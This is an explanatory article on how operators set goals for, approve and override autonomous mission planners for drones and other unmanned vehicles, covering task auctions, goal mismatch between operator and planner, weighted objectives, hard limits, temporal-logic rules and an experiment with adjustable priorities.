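# How operators set goals for, approve and override autonomous mission planners

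## How an operator and a mission planner divide the work

An autonomous mission planner is software that turns a person's goals and limits into task assignments, routes and timings for one or more unmanned vehicles, such as drones, boats, submersibles, ground robots or planetary rovers. The person, usually called the operator, states what the mission should achieve, reviews the plan and can override it. This division of work was not possible with older unmanned vehicles, because somebody had to steer them.

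### From steering one vehicle to supervising several

*Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes a hypothetical submersible that has to travel from point a to point d by way of b and c, through strong currents and past obstacles. The three versions of the mission differ mostly in who responds to unexpected problems. In the manual version, a person pilots the vehicle all the way. When the water turns rough, the pilot judges how bad it is, steers clear and skips a stop to make up the time. In the middle version, the person names the main targets and the vehicle finds its own path between them, but the person still has to rearrange the stops if it falls behind. In the most autonomous version, a person still sets the goals, but the software compares the time each leg took with the time it should have taken.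 If the vehicle is late, the software reroutes, reschedules or changes the priorities without help.

Drone control changed in a similar way. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2011), Cummings, How and colleagues described point-and-click flying as already routine. The operator clicks a place on a map, and the onboard software works out the controls. Each click instructs only one vehicle, but their own system let the operator set tasks for the whole group, such as searching a stretch of coast, while software chose which vehicle would go and when.

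Engineers call this division of work supervisory control. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists five roles for the human, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. In roughly this order, the operator plans the course of action, instructs the automation, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the outcome before the next mission. How much the operator needs to monitor and intervene depends on how well they planned and instructed.

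One reason to give one person several vehicles is that unmanned vehicles often need more operators than comparable crewed ones, as Clare, Cummings and colleagues pointed out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), and those operators are expensive to train and employ. Another reason is speed. The National Research Council argued in *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) that a vehicle with a fast planning cycle can achieve as much as a longer-lasting vehicle with a slow one. There is less choice under water, because a submersible can exchange very little data with its operator during a mission.

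The number of vehicles that one person can manage depends heavily on how much manual work each one demands. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants commanded missiles while messages interrupted them. Their performance declined beyond 16 missiles, close to the limit of 17 aircraft found in studies of air traffic controllers. Other studies found lower limits for drones. A figure like 16 therefore applies to vehicles that mostly operate on their own and should not be applied to drones that need regular attention.

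In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million in awards for software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for a fleet of mixed vehicles. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the US Department of War said in November that the programme had advanced, but it will publish the results only when the challenge ends. In Europe, the defence company Thales has begun flight trials of a system for several drones under one operator, Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports.

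Civil users want drones for farming, deliveries, emergency response and inspecting structures that run for miles. US law has held them back because routine flights beyond the operator's sight require case-by-case waivers. A proposed federal rule would replace the waivers with a standing system of permits, and CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* reports that a draft went to the White House's regulatory reviewers in July 2026. Under the proposal, the aviation regulator would judge each plan to fly multiple drones individually, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

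### The OPS-USERS test bed

Several experiments on operators and planners have used the Onboard Planning System for Unmanned Vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance (OPS-USERS), developed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the company Aurora Flight Sciences. One operator in a simulated command centre supervises four vehicles: a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed fixed-wing drone. The first three search an area of land and water for moving targets. When one finds a target, the operator classifies it as hostile, friendly or unknown and gives it a priority. The vehicles then track hostile targets until the operator allows the armed drone to fire. The experiments ran in simulation, although Clare and colleagues note that the same displays have controlled real small aircraft and ground vehicles.

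Only the operator may identify targets or approve weapon launches, and every launch needs approval. The software handles all refuelling. It also proposes a schedule, which the operator can accept, reject or change. The operator cannot give orders to individual vehicles, but an operator who dislikes where they are searching can add a search task on the map, which forces the software to reallocate the fleet.

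The planning software runs in two places. A central mission manager on the ground checks whether the fleet can carry out a given set of tasks and shows the operator the resulting schedule. Once the operator approves the set, a module aboard each vehicle selects tasks from it and plans the routes. No single computer plans for the whole fleet, so the vehicles can carry on if the link to the ground fails, and two of them can swap tasks without permission. The operator therefore approves the fleet's tasks but doesn't choose which vehicle attempts each one.

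### From goals to task assignments

A planner needs inputs that only people can supply. The National Research Council lists high-level objectives, operational constraints and rules of engagement, which are orders that set what the force may do and when. These must be put in a form that software can calculate with. Goals become terms in an objective function, the formula the planner uses to score plans and pick the best. In the original version of OPS-USERS, the score rose with the number of tasks assigned, weighted by priority, and fell as switching times grew. Some limits stay outside the score as hard constraints, which no acceptable plan may break. For example, a vehicle must refuel before its tank runs dry, even if staying out would raise the score.

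OPS-USERS then assigns tasks to vehicles using the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a kind of auction. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the algorithm for fleets with no central planner. It alternates between two phases. In the first, each vehicle builds an ordered bundle of tasks, always adding the one that would most improve its own plan, and bids the size of that improvement. In the second, neighbouring vehicles exchange bids and each task goes to the highest bidder. The phases repeat until nothing changes.

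In this example, which uses invented numbers, a drone and a boat have three tasks to divide between them: track a ship, search a bay and photograph a bridge. With an empty plan, the drone would gain 10 points from the ship, 9 from the bay and 6 from the bridge, so it puts the ship first in its plan. The bay is then a detour and adds only 5 points, and the bridge adds 2 after that. The boat is nearer the ship and also puts it first, for 12 points. The bay then adds 4 and the bridge 1.

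| Task | Drone's first bid | Boat's first bid | Drone's second bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track the ship | 10 | 12 | none | Boat |
| Search the bay | 5 | 4 | 9 | Drone |
| Photograph the bridge | 2 | 1 | 4 | Drone |

When the two exchange bids, the boat wins the ship by 12 to 10. The drone has the higher bids on the bay and the bridge, so the boat gives those up. The drone must give them up too, because its bids of 5 and 2 assumed it would be coming from the ship, which it has now lost. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) states, for a later version of the algorithm, that a robot that loses a task also releases every task after it in the bundle, because each task's value depends on those before it. The drone therefore bids again from an empty plan. The bay now adds 9 and the bridge, after the bay, adds 4. The boat cannot beat either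 bid, and the auction ends with a total of 12 + 9 + 4 = 25 points.

The two vehicles could divide the tasks by sharing only their bids, without knowing each other's position or route. In OPS-USERS the method produced plans for four vehicles and ten tasks in under a second. Choi and colleagues proved that the auction always ends with no task claimed twice and that the result meets a minimum standard, though it may not be the best plan. The proof assumes that a task never becomes more valuable because a vehicle has more to do, which was true in the example. Real scores can break this pattern, as they do in *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), which uses a variant of the algorithm to divide observations among satellites and adjusts the bids so that the satellites still reach agreement.

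### Routes, schedules and replanning

Once a vehicle has its tasks, its route depends on the schedule. If there is no time to spare, the OPS-USERS software computes the fastest path that avoids obstacles. Otherwise, the vehicle loiters or searches on the way, depending on which the operator chose before the mission.

To plan a search, the software divides the area into cells and keeps, for each cell, the probability that it holds a target nobody has found. When a vehicle passes over, the probability falls according to

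p(new) = p(old) × (1 − f),

where f is the fraction of the cell that the vehicle observed. A cell at 0.2 drops to 0.1 if the vehicle sees half of it. Probability also spreads into neighbouring cells as time passes, because the targets move. The software then picks the route with the best chance of revealing something new. The trouble is that the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so in the experiment that Cummings and colleagues ran, the software looked only four waypoints ahead. A promising area on the far side of the map could lie outside the calculation altogether. That is a good reason to have a person involved, since the operator sees the whole map and can put a search task there.

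Throughout the mission, the vehicles exchange their positions, planned paths and latest estimates of target locations once a second. They revisit known targets rather than watching them continuously. The planner schedules these visits according to how fast uncertainty about a target's position grows, which depends on its last known speed. If the uncertainty grows too large, the system treats the target as lost and adds it back to the search. One notable gap is that the system does not model uncertainty about the vehicles themselves, so its plans do not account for possible engine failure.

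The planner has to replan when new information makes the current plan a poor one. The National Research Council found that in 2005 people prepared most mission plans before launch, and that changing them after a surprise depended heavily on human effort. OPS-USERS could typically produce an improved plan every ten seconds. In its standard form, it alerted the operator when a new plan's predicted score was 10% better than the current plan's, and the operator decided whether to adopt it.

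### Mental models and situation awareness

To approve a plan they didn't work out themselves, operators need both a mental model of the system and situation awareness. A mental model is a working picture of how the system behaves, which operators use to explain and predict what it will do. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in the mission, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It goes out of date within minutes, whereas a mental model can last for years.

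If the boat leaves its search area with half a tank of fuel and heads for base, an operator with good situation awareness notices at once and realises that nobody will be searching the bay for the next twenty minutes. OPS-USERS sometimes sends a vehicle to refuel early if that allows it to finish more tasks on time. An operator whose mental model includes this rule will understand why the boat left. One whose model lacks it may suspect a fault and add tasks to bring the boat back, which would spoil a sensible plan. An operator may also understand the refuelling rule but fail to notice that the boat has gone.

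Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group helps run the American prize challenge, said that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". Good design can help operators understand why. Chen and colleagues describe a simulated exploration task in which a software assistant supervised the simpler robots for some operators and helped them plan. Those operators had more accurate mental models of what the robots could do, and explored more efficiently, than operators without the assistant.

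### The operator's three tasks

In practice, Sheridan's five roles reduce to three tasks for the operator of a mission planner. The first is setting goals, which means saying what the vehicles should achieve, what matters most and what they must not do. In OPS-USERS, the operator does this by creating search tasks, classifying targets and ranking them. Difficulties can start here because the operator's goals may differ from those in the objective function.

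The operator's second task is to approve plans. The operator has only a few seconds to judge a schedule that the software built from more combinations than a person could check. Some systems, however, carry out the plan unless the operator objects.

The operator's third job is to override the plan when it is wrong or the mission has changed. In OPS-USERS, even overrides go through the planner. The operator can refuse a schedule or add a task, but the software still chooses which vehicle responds, so the operator has to predict how the planner will act on a correction.

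## Why the operator and the planner see different missions

Operators will find it hard to predict how a planner will act on a correction if they don't know which goals it is working from. The US Navy ran into this problem in the mid-2000s with its Intelligent Autonomy programme, which developed planning software for mixed groups of unmanned vehicles. The programme aimed to manage five to ten vehicles of three to five types from one control station, according to Steinberg in *NAWCAD S&T Abstract*. One contractor completed a simulation with four submersibles and two drones, and the Navy asked seven operators to evaluate the programme's software.

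Linegang, Stoner and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning*, reported that experts who worked with the planning software sometimes questioned its plans and the vehicles' behaviour. The experts also struggled to enter mission parameters in the form the software required, and to understand how and why it had arrived at a plan. The paper proposed that these problems arose because people conceive of a mission planning problem differently from the way the software represents it, and called aligning the two the programme's "key challenge".

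### Two roles in a control loop

The paper's model gives the operator two roles. As the "goal agent", the operator specifies the mission's goals and constraints. The operator also reviews, approves, executes or overrides the planned actions, and the amount of this work depends on how autonomous the system is. The paper concentrates on goal-setting because it traces later disagreements about plans to that step.

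The model treats the whole mission as a control loop. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with the setting on the dial and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. The difference between the temperature and the setting is called the error. In the mission loop, the operator states goals, the planner turns them into actions, and the vehicles carry out those actions unless the operator intervenes. The operator and the planner both monitor the mission for error, which here means a gap between what is happening and what ought to be happening. If the error is large enough, somebody or something has to change the plan.

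A thermostat corrects the error between the temperature and a single setting. In the mission loop, the operator and the planner each have their own goals, so the error measured against the operator's goals can differ from the error measured against the planner's, even for the same vehicles at the same moment.

### Explicit, implicit and pre-programmed goals

Linegang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of goal. Explicit goals are those that the operator has stated to the planner, such as identifying threats in a region. Implicit goals are those that the operator holds but hasn't stated, such as not alerting the enemy. Pre-programmed goals are those that designers built into the software, such as using as little fuel as possible. Put roughly:

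operator's error = shortfall on explicit goals + shortfall on implicit goals

planner's error = shortfall on explicit goals + shortfall on pre-programmed goals

On a long patrol far from base, the operator may care about fuel as much as the planner's designers did. The planner could therefore produce sensible plans for months and then a poor one on the first mission where secrecy matters more than fuel, even though its software has not changed.

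Military habits discourage operators from stating all their goals. Many Western armed forces use mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and the desired result, and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues explain in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that this approach depends on trust and a shared understanding of the problem. A human crew on a secret reconnaissance flight would know to avoid enemy radar without being told, but a planner will avoid it only if radar exposure appears in its objective function or constraints.

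Everyday drone commands are often ambiguous or incomplete too. To reflect this, *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) presents test missions for AI-controlled drones with handwritten instructions, some of them left mildly ambiguous and incomplete.

Some goals are also difficult to put into a formula. Clare and colleagues cite Howe and colleagues, who built a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network and argued that a formula written in advance could hardly capture everything a person values, partly because people's judgements are probably nonlinear. For example, an operator might barely mind the first minute of radar exposure but consider the tenth disastrous, and a formula that gives every minute the same penalty would not reflect this. The software may also lack information that the person is using.

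Designers can't solve the problem by guessing the missing goals, because commanders differ. Hepworth and colleagues point out that in combat, two decision makers with different priorities can reach very different outcomes from the same information.

### An example with two routes

In this invented example, a commander asks for photographs of a harbour and the planner finds two routes for the drone. Route A is 80 km long and keeps the drone within enemy radar cover for 20 minutes. Route B is 110 km long but keeps it there for only 2 minutes. The planner is pre-programmed to keep the distance short, so it scores each route by its length in kilometres and chooses the lower score. The commander also wants the drone to stay undetected and would accept 5 km of extra flying to avoid each minute of exposure, but hasn't told the planner this.

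| Route | Length | Time in radar cover | Planner's score | Commander's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 km | 20 minutes | 80 | 80 + (20 × 5) = 180 |
| B | 110 km | 2 minutes | 110 | 110 + (2 × 5) = 120 |

The planner picks A, which it scores as 30 km better than B. To the commander, A is worse than B by the equivalent of 60 km. The planner's arithmetic is correct and the harbour appears in both plans, so a search for software faults would find nothing.

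The commander doesn't have to care very much about radar to prefer B. It is 30 km longer but involves 18 fewer minutes of exposure, so it is the better choice for anyone willing to travel more than about 1.7 km further to avoid a minute of exposure.

Now suppose the drone sets off on route A and meets a headwind. To save fuel, the planner finds a shortcut that takes 5 km off the route but adds 4 minutes inside radar cover. This improves the planner's score from 80 to 75 but worsens the commander's from 180 to 195. Each time the planner improves its own score in this way, it makes the commander's worse, which is why Linegang and colleagues expect execution to amplify a mismatch that may have looked small on the planning screen.

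The commander's attempts to fix the problem can also go wrong. If the commander adds a waypoint to pull the drone out of radar coverage, the planner will send the drone there and then take the shortest path onward, which may lead back into coverage. The planner seems to the commander to be ignoring the correction, but it received only an extra place to visit, not the reason for visiting it.

*OrchVis* (2025) describes a similar pattern with AI agents that carry out tasks such as buying airline tickets. Users often have a different goal in mind from the one the agent has inferred, and they tend to examine its individual steps only when the result seems wrong. The paper recommends agreeing on the goal before the agent starts. That advice matters more for a drone, because the operator can't undo 20 minutes of radar exposure.

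### When the stated goals are out of date or the facts differ

A mismatch can also arise when the operator did state a goal. At the start of a mission, an operator may tell the planner to avoid areas where the enemy could detect a vehicle and areas where the vehicle could be lost. The operator may later decide that detection has become an acceptable risk but loss has not. Linegang and colleagues point out that the planner may go on treating both kinds of area as equally important to avoid. The planner is then more cautious than the operator wants.

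Disagreements can come from different information as well as different goals. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives the example of a planner that accounts for three constraints when the operator knows, perhaps from an intelligence report, that one of them is unimportant. In the harbour example, the commander might have learned that the radar was switched off. A planner set to avoid radar would then choose route B and fly 30 km unnecessarily. The commander and the planner have the same goals here but different information, so the three kinds of goal do not explain the disagreement. Linegang's team presents conflicting goals as one source of conflict and does not rule out others.

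The remedy depends on whether the planner lacks a fact or a goal. The operator can supply a missing fact, but has to notice that a goal is missing and find a way to express it, for instance by changing the weights in the objective function on systems that allow this.

### What operators have said and done

The Navy complaints fit the model, but they are weak evidence. They come from a presentation at a programme review in August 2005, and Linegang and colleagues do not report how many experts objected, how often, or what was in the plans they disliked. Difficulty entering parameters could be a sign of mismatched goals, but a badly designed form would also cause it.

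In a study by Hanson and colleagues, participants worked with an algorithm that scheduled several drones. According to Clare and colleagues, the participants wanted to know why the algorithm made certain recommendations, and when they planned routes themselves, they thought less about numerical optimisation than about overall goals and tactical objectives. An operator may think "get in quietly and be out before dawn", while the planner needs a distance, a deadline and a penalty. Hanson's team argued that letting operators communicate tactical goals to the algorithm would increase their trust and produce plans closer to what they wanted.

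In an experiment by Forest and colleagues, as Clare and colleagues describe it, participants used an algorithm to plan a mission for several drones against targets with known values and risks. The instructions encouraged them to maximise the total value of the targets and minimise the mission time. Some versions of the interface also let them change the weights of five factors in the planner's formula: target value, risk, distance, time and the share of the available missiles used. A version that did not allow any changes to the formula produced the best plans by target value and time, but participants gave their highest ratings to the version with the most control. In discussions afterwards, they confirmed that they had set their own risk tolerances and considered more than value and time.

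These participants had implicit goals and acted on them, as the model predicts. It is harder to say whether they should have. If the instructions described the mission completely, the participants made their plans worse. If a real commander would have worried about losing aircraft, the instructions left out something important and the participants were right to add it. Linegang and colleagues generally take the second view, since they count explicit and implicit goals together as the true goals of a mission. But an operator's private preference may conflict with the commander's orders, and a planner that followed the operator would then be serving the operator when it should serve the commander.

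The experiment had only six participants. They had up to 15 minutes to plan, and each run of the algorithm took 20 to 30 seconds, so the results may not apply to an operator who has to judge a new plan in a few seconds.

### Perhaps the plan is simply bad

Experts may object to a plan because it is bad by anybody's standards, and such an objection isn't evidence of a hidden goal. Planning software does produce such plans. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) tested language models as planners for an underwater vehicle, with five attempts at each of two missions. The tests checked whether each step was possible at the point where it appeared, whether the plan would complete the mission, and whether it contained redundant or contradictory steps. Only GPT-OSS produced any workable plans for a mission that included inspecting anodes, though it succeeded every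 time on a simpler mission, a single inspection to make a 3D map.

Scoring the rejected plans on the explicit goals alone can separate the two explanations. If a plan scores badly, the planner has failed at its own task, but if it scores well, the operator must be using some other goal or other information. Forest's experiment comes close to this comparison because it had official measures, and participants ended up with plans that scored lower on them, but some participants may just have been bad at adjusting the weights. Linegang and colleagues report no such comparison for the Navy software, so some of the experts may have been objecting to ordinary planning errors.

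The 2006 paper offered its model and some display concepts for showing operators what was influencing the planner, but it did not include a controlled test of the model. The team presented the concepts to several groups of experts, whose reactions sometimes contradicted each other, and then used the model to decide which criticisms to act on. This may have been a sensible way to develop a display, but it means the feedback cannot also serve as a test of the model.

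### Is the mismatch a central obstacle to greater autonomy?

Linegang and colleagues called alignment the key challenge for one Navy programme. A broader claim, that it is a central obstacle to greater autonomy in general, needs four premises:

1. As vehicles become more autonomous, operators control them less through direct commands and more through stated goals.
2. Operators do not state everything they want, and sometimes cannot.
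3. The planner settles whatever is left using goals that its designers chose, which may not be the operator's.
4. Operators who find their goals neglected have to check, correct or redo the plans, so they cannot supervise more vehicles or delegate more decisions.

If all four are true, better algorithms alone will not make greater autonomy useful. They could even make matters worse. In the harbour example, a strong planner would always find the shortcut through radar cover that a weak one might have missed.

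Almost by definition, operators give these planners goals instead of commands, and there is good reason to think that operators leave goals unstated. Clare and colleagues note that planning algorithms typically score plans on variables that designers picked in advance, with fixed weights. They also note that participants in several earlier experiments complained that the planner's results did not match their own goals.

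The weakest of the four claims is that this mismatch harms missions or limits how many vehicles an operator can manage. Complaints show that operators are unhappy, but they don't show either effect. In an MIT thesis, Thomer (2007) designed controls and displays to give users more insight into an algorithm that routed military aircraft to enemy targets. The design significantly affected users' trust and the algorithm's performance, but it affected the quality of the final plans only in some cases. If poor understanding had been the users' main problem, the plans would probably have improved more consistently.

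The OFFSET programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, is a more direct challenge. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a system that its developers tested at five urban training ranges over four years. By the later exercises, they could consistently field large swarms using mission-level objectives, and one exercise examined whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres. Any mismatch between operator and software evidently did not prevent autonomy on that scale. But the developers had years of field experiments in which to adapt the software and its interface to this kind of mission, whereas the Navy needed a planner that was useful to commanders whose priorities might change between missions.

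### Other things that hold autonomy back

Even perfect agreement about goals would leave several other obstacles, including poor sensing. *PEACE* (2026), which describes a drone planner built on a language model, separates planning errors from perception and execution problems. Its planner receives information about its surroundings only through snapshots from the drone's perception system, so a series of poor snapshots can lead to a poor plan however clearly the operator stated the goal.

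Reliability and upkeep matter too. *User Interface and Watchstation Improvements Required for Multi-vehicle USV Operations* (Schmidt and Bergeron, 2025) reports on a project with unmanned boats that examined endurance, maintenance and refuelling as well as the mental load on operators. One person who can supervise ten boats might still need a crew ashore to keep them running.

Poor communications make mismatched goals more serious. Hepworth and colleagues list limited bandwidth, delays and unstable signals among the difficulties of using robots in military conditions. An operator who sees the drone turn towards the radar can intervene only while the link is working. If it fails, the vehicle continues with the goals it had at the time, and the operator can no longer add anything they left unstated.

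In some fields, the law limits autonomy more than any mismatch between the planner's goals and the operator's. The US requires a waiver for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, however accurately the planner represents the operator's goals. For weapons, the group of government experts that discusses autonomous systems at the United Nations now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A rule requiring this would restrict autonomy even if the planner's goals matched the commander's exactly.

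The operator may also be wrong. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) argues that the system has to recognise what the operator wants and also check the requested manoeuvre against the vehicle's capabilities, the airspace and the mission, because the manoeuvre may be unsafe in the current conditions. It may therefore be right to put a pre-programmed goal, such as keeping a fuel reserve, ahead of some operator requests.

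The mismatch between operator and planner is most plausibly the central problem when the sensors, links and algorithms already work well and the operator has to balance competing aims. Naval reconnaissance fits this description better than most missions, because a vehicle usually has to approach a target to learn more about it, and by approaching it risks being detected or destroyed. The mismatch is a lesser problem for a drone that inspects a pipeline under a waiver.

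### The Defense Science Board's six barriers

Ten years after the Navy paper, a panel advising the US Department of Defense looked at the question more broadly. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) treats trust as the core issue in the wider adoption of autonomous systems and lists six barriers to it:

- The machine senses and reasons differently from a person, so it may be working from different assumptions about its surroundings.
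- The machine lacks awareness of its own condition or its environment. It may fail to recognise false GPS signals, for example.
- People cannot easily observe, predict, redirect or audit what the machine does.
- People and machines have little mutual understanding of common goals.
- The interface is ineffective. Pointing and clicking with a mouse can be too slow when time is short.
- Some machines continue to learn after testing, so the original tests no longer describe how they behave.

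Only the barrier about common goals closely matches the Navy paper's diagnosis, although differences in sensing and poor observability would make a mismatch between the operator and the planner harder to notice. The study does not rank the six barriers. Elsewhere it lists obstacles that have little to do with trust between an operator and a planner, such as enemies who try to deceive or destroy the vehicles.

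The Defense Science Board provides evidence of serious harm, which the planning experiments lack. It attributes many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s to conflicts between the goals of the crew and those of the flight computer. In its example, the pilots were trying to stay on the glide slope (the descent path to the runway) while the computer was executing a go-around (climbing away to try the landing again). Better training can help pilots recognise such conflicts, but the Board suggests that future systems may also need more information about what the operator is trying to achieve. In 2016, it classed rule-based coordination of several vehicles as already available, but thought that machines might come to understand intent only in the long term.

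*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes making agreement about goals a condition for using military AI, with a system judged partly on how well its objectives and behaviour match the commander's goals and the rules of engagement. The paper says that this is difficult to measure and that complete assurance is arguably impossible, so it suggests a threshold, such as no violations of certain constraints during extensive testing. Such a test would catch a planner that broke a stated rule, but it would pass the planner that chose route A, because the commander never set a limit on radar exposure.

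## Setting goals, priorities and limits

The commander in the harbour example could have kept the drone off route A by giving radar exposure a weight in the planner's objective function, setting a hard limit on it, or writing a rule about when the drone may enter radar cover. These methods can produce different plans even when the commander wants the same thing.

### How much detail to give

The most detailed kind of order is a list of waypoints, with notes on what the sensors should do at each one. In *High-level Mission Specification and Planning for Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems using Delegation*, Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström (2013) argued that writing such lists is slow and prone to error, partly because no software checks that the finished list is correct. They wanted to let operators leave details open. In their example, an aircraft must scan an area with a colour camera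 from a height of 30 to 50 metres and may then choose among several landing sites, so the order still works if one site closes during the flight.

Operators can also state only the results they want. In *On Mixed-Initiative Planning and Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Chrpa, Pinto and colleagues (2015) tried this with three submersibles in a harbour in Porto. The operator pointed to places on a map and chose a sensor for each. The planner then decided which vehicle would do each task and in what order, keeping the mission short without draining any battery.

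This saves the operator a lot of work but leaves more decisions to the planner. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, separates what an operator wants done from how they want it done. The Porto operators could specify what to survey, but the planner was pre-programmed to minimize mission time. An operator with a different priority needed a way to change how the planner scored its plans.

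### Weighted objectives

The usual way to combine several goals is a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures something about the plan, such as its length, and each w sets how much that measurement counts. In the harbour example a lower score is better. If length has a weight of 1 and each minute of radar exposure has a weight of w kilometres, the two routes score as follows:

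- Route A: 80 + 20w
- Route B: 110 + 2w

The scores are equal when 80 + 20w = 110 + 2w, so 18w = 30 and w is about 1.67 km per minute. The planner picks A below that weight and B above it.

Near the switching point, a tiny change in the weight swaps 18 minutes of exposure for 30 km of flying, but elsewhere even a large change may have no effect. The planner chooses B whether w is 2 or 50, so an operator who moved a slider between those values might think the slider was broken. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026) reports the same effect in a scheduler for drones that run computing tasks. The scheduler accepts new weights while it is running, but beyond a certain range, more extreme weights do not produce more extreme results.

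Weighted sums express trade-offs well, but they can miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose the drone could also take route C, which is 98 km long with 10 minutes of exposure. C scores better than A only if w is above 1.8, and better than B only if w is below 1.5. No weight the commander could set on the slider satisfies both conditions, so the planner will never choose C.

Mismatched units can also distort the weights. If the commander enters a weight of 5 per minute of exposure but the software measures exposure in seconds, exposure will count 60 times as much as intended.

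### Hard limits

Now suppose the commander sets a cap on exposure instead of a weight, and the planner picks the shortest route that stays within it.

| Cap on radar exposure | Routes within the cap | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes or more | A, B and C | A |
| 10 to just under 20 minutes | B and C | C |
| 2 to just under 10 minutes | B | B |
| Under 2 minutes | None | No plan |

The cap makes route C available and guarantees that the planner will not exceed the exposure limit to shorten the route. However, the planner ignores differences in exposure below the cap. With a cap of 12 minutes, it would accept two more minutes of exposure on route C to save 100 metres. A commander who wants exposure to be low, and never above 12 minutes, needs both a cap and a weight. With that cap and a weight of 5, the planner would choose route B.

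Schneider makes a similar point about the instruction to "operate safely", which is too vague for software to follow. He divides it into a hard constraint against crossing critical thresholds and a weaker goal of staying within the normal operating range. The vehicle can then approach a threshold when something important requires it, but can't cross it. Some limits need exceptions. An aircraft must break a rule against descending below the minimum safe altitude every time it lands, so Schneider's scheme lets the operator override such limits.

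A cap of one minute leaves no feasible plan in the harbour example. A planner that treats the cap as absolute cannot offer the nearest alternative, even though B exceeds it by only a minute. When the system that Chrpa and colleagues built found no feasible plan, it notified the operator, who then had to relax the constraints step by step until a plan appeared. In their example with two submersibles and three tasks, the planner returns no plan if neither vehicle has enough energy for the last task, even though it has already found vehicles for the other two.

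Software can help by identifying the conflict. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) presents a method that checks before planning starts whether a mission is possible and shows the operator which parts are not. The operator still has to decide what to give up. In the harbour example, the commander could allow another minute of exposure or go without the photographs, depending on how much the photographs matter.

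### Rules about order and timing

Weights and caps on totals cannot easily express an order such as "photograph the harbour within an hour, but stay out of radar cover until the jammer is on". Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) uses a version with three main operators:

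- "Always" means that a condition holds throughout a period.
- "Eventually" means that it holds at some point in the period.
- "Until" means that one condition holds up to the moment when another becomes true.

The order to the drone then becomes:

eventually[0, 60] (harbour photographed) and (outside radar cover) until[0, 60] (jammer on)

The numbers are minutes from the start of the mission. Such rules can also cover a group of vehicles. *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) gives the example of a mission that needs two or more vehicles to survey a pair of regions and one to visit a third region during a set period, while all the vehicles obey safety constraints.

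The language is precise, but its words do not always have their everyday meanings. The same paper defines "until" so that the second condition must become true within the interval. If nobody switches the jammer on within the hour, the drone has broken the rule above even if it never went near the radar. Most people who told a pilot to stay out of radar cover until the jammer was on would not mean that the pilot had disobeyed if the jammer stayed off.

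In its simplest form, a temporal rule also only separates plans that satisfy it from plans that don't, so the planner can't use it to rank the acceptable plans. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) deals with this by attaching weights to the parts of a rule and learning their values from users' feedback.

Complicated rules can make planning slow. In a demonstration from *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification*, the planner took 286 seconds to plan a 30-second mission from one complicated rule. Splitting the rule into simpler parts cut this to 41 seconds, still longer than the mission.

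### An experiment with adjustable priorities

Operators may need to change the planner's priorities when their orders change. Clare and colleagues tested whether being able to do so helps, using a modified version of OPS-USERS. Thirty participants each ran two 20-minute missions. Ten used the original objective function, which they could not change. Another ten could choose one of five priorities at a time, and the last ten could choose any combination. The priorities were covering new area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel.

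Selected priorities had a weight of 1.0 and unselected ones 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero when unselected, so that the software would not plan strikes without permission. The team offered only on and off settings because people who adjust a number from a starting value often adjust it too little.

In one mission, the rules of engagement stayed the same throughout: track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, they changed every five minutes:

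1. Cover as much area as possible, and do not destroy anything.
2. Search the two southern quadrants, then track known targets, and still do not destroy anything.
3. Track all targets closely. Saving fuel comes second and destroying hostile targets third.
4. Destroy all hostile targets.

The table gives some of the results from the mission with changing orders.

| Average result | Fixed priorities | One priority at a time | Any combination |
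|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found in the first five minutes, out of ten | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Targets found by the end | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Area covered | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Operators who destroyed a target against orders | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

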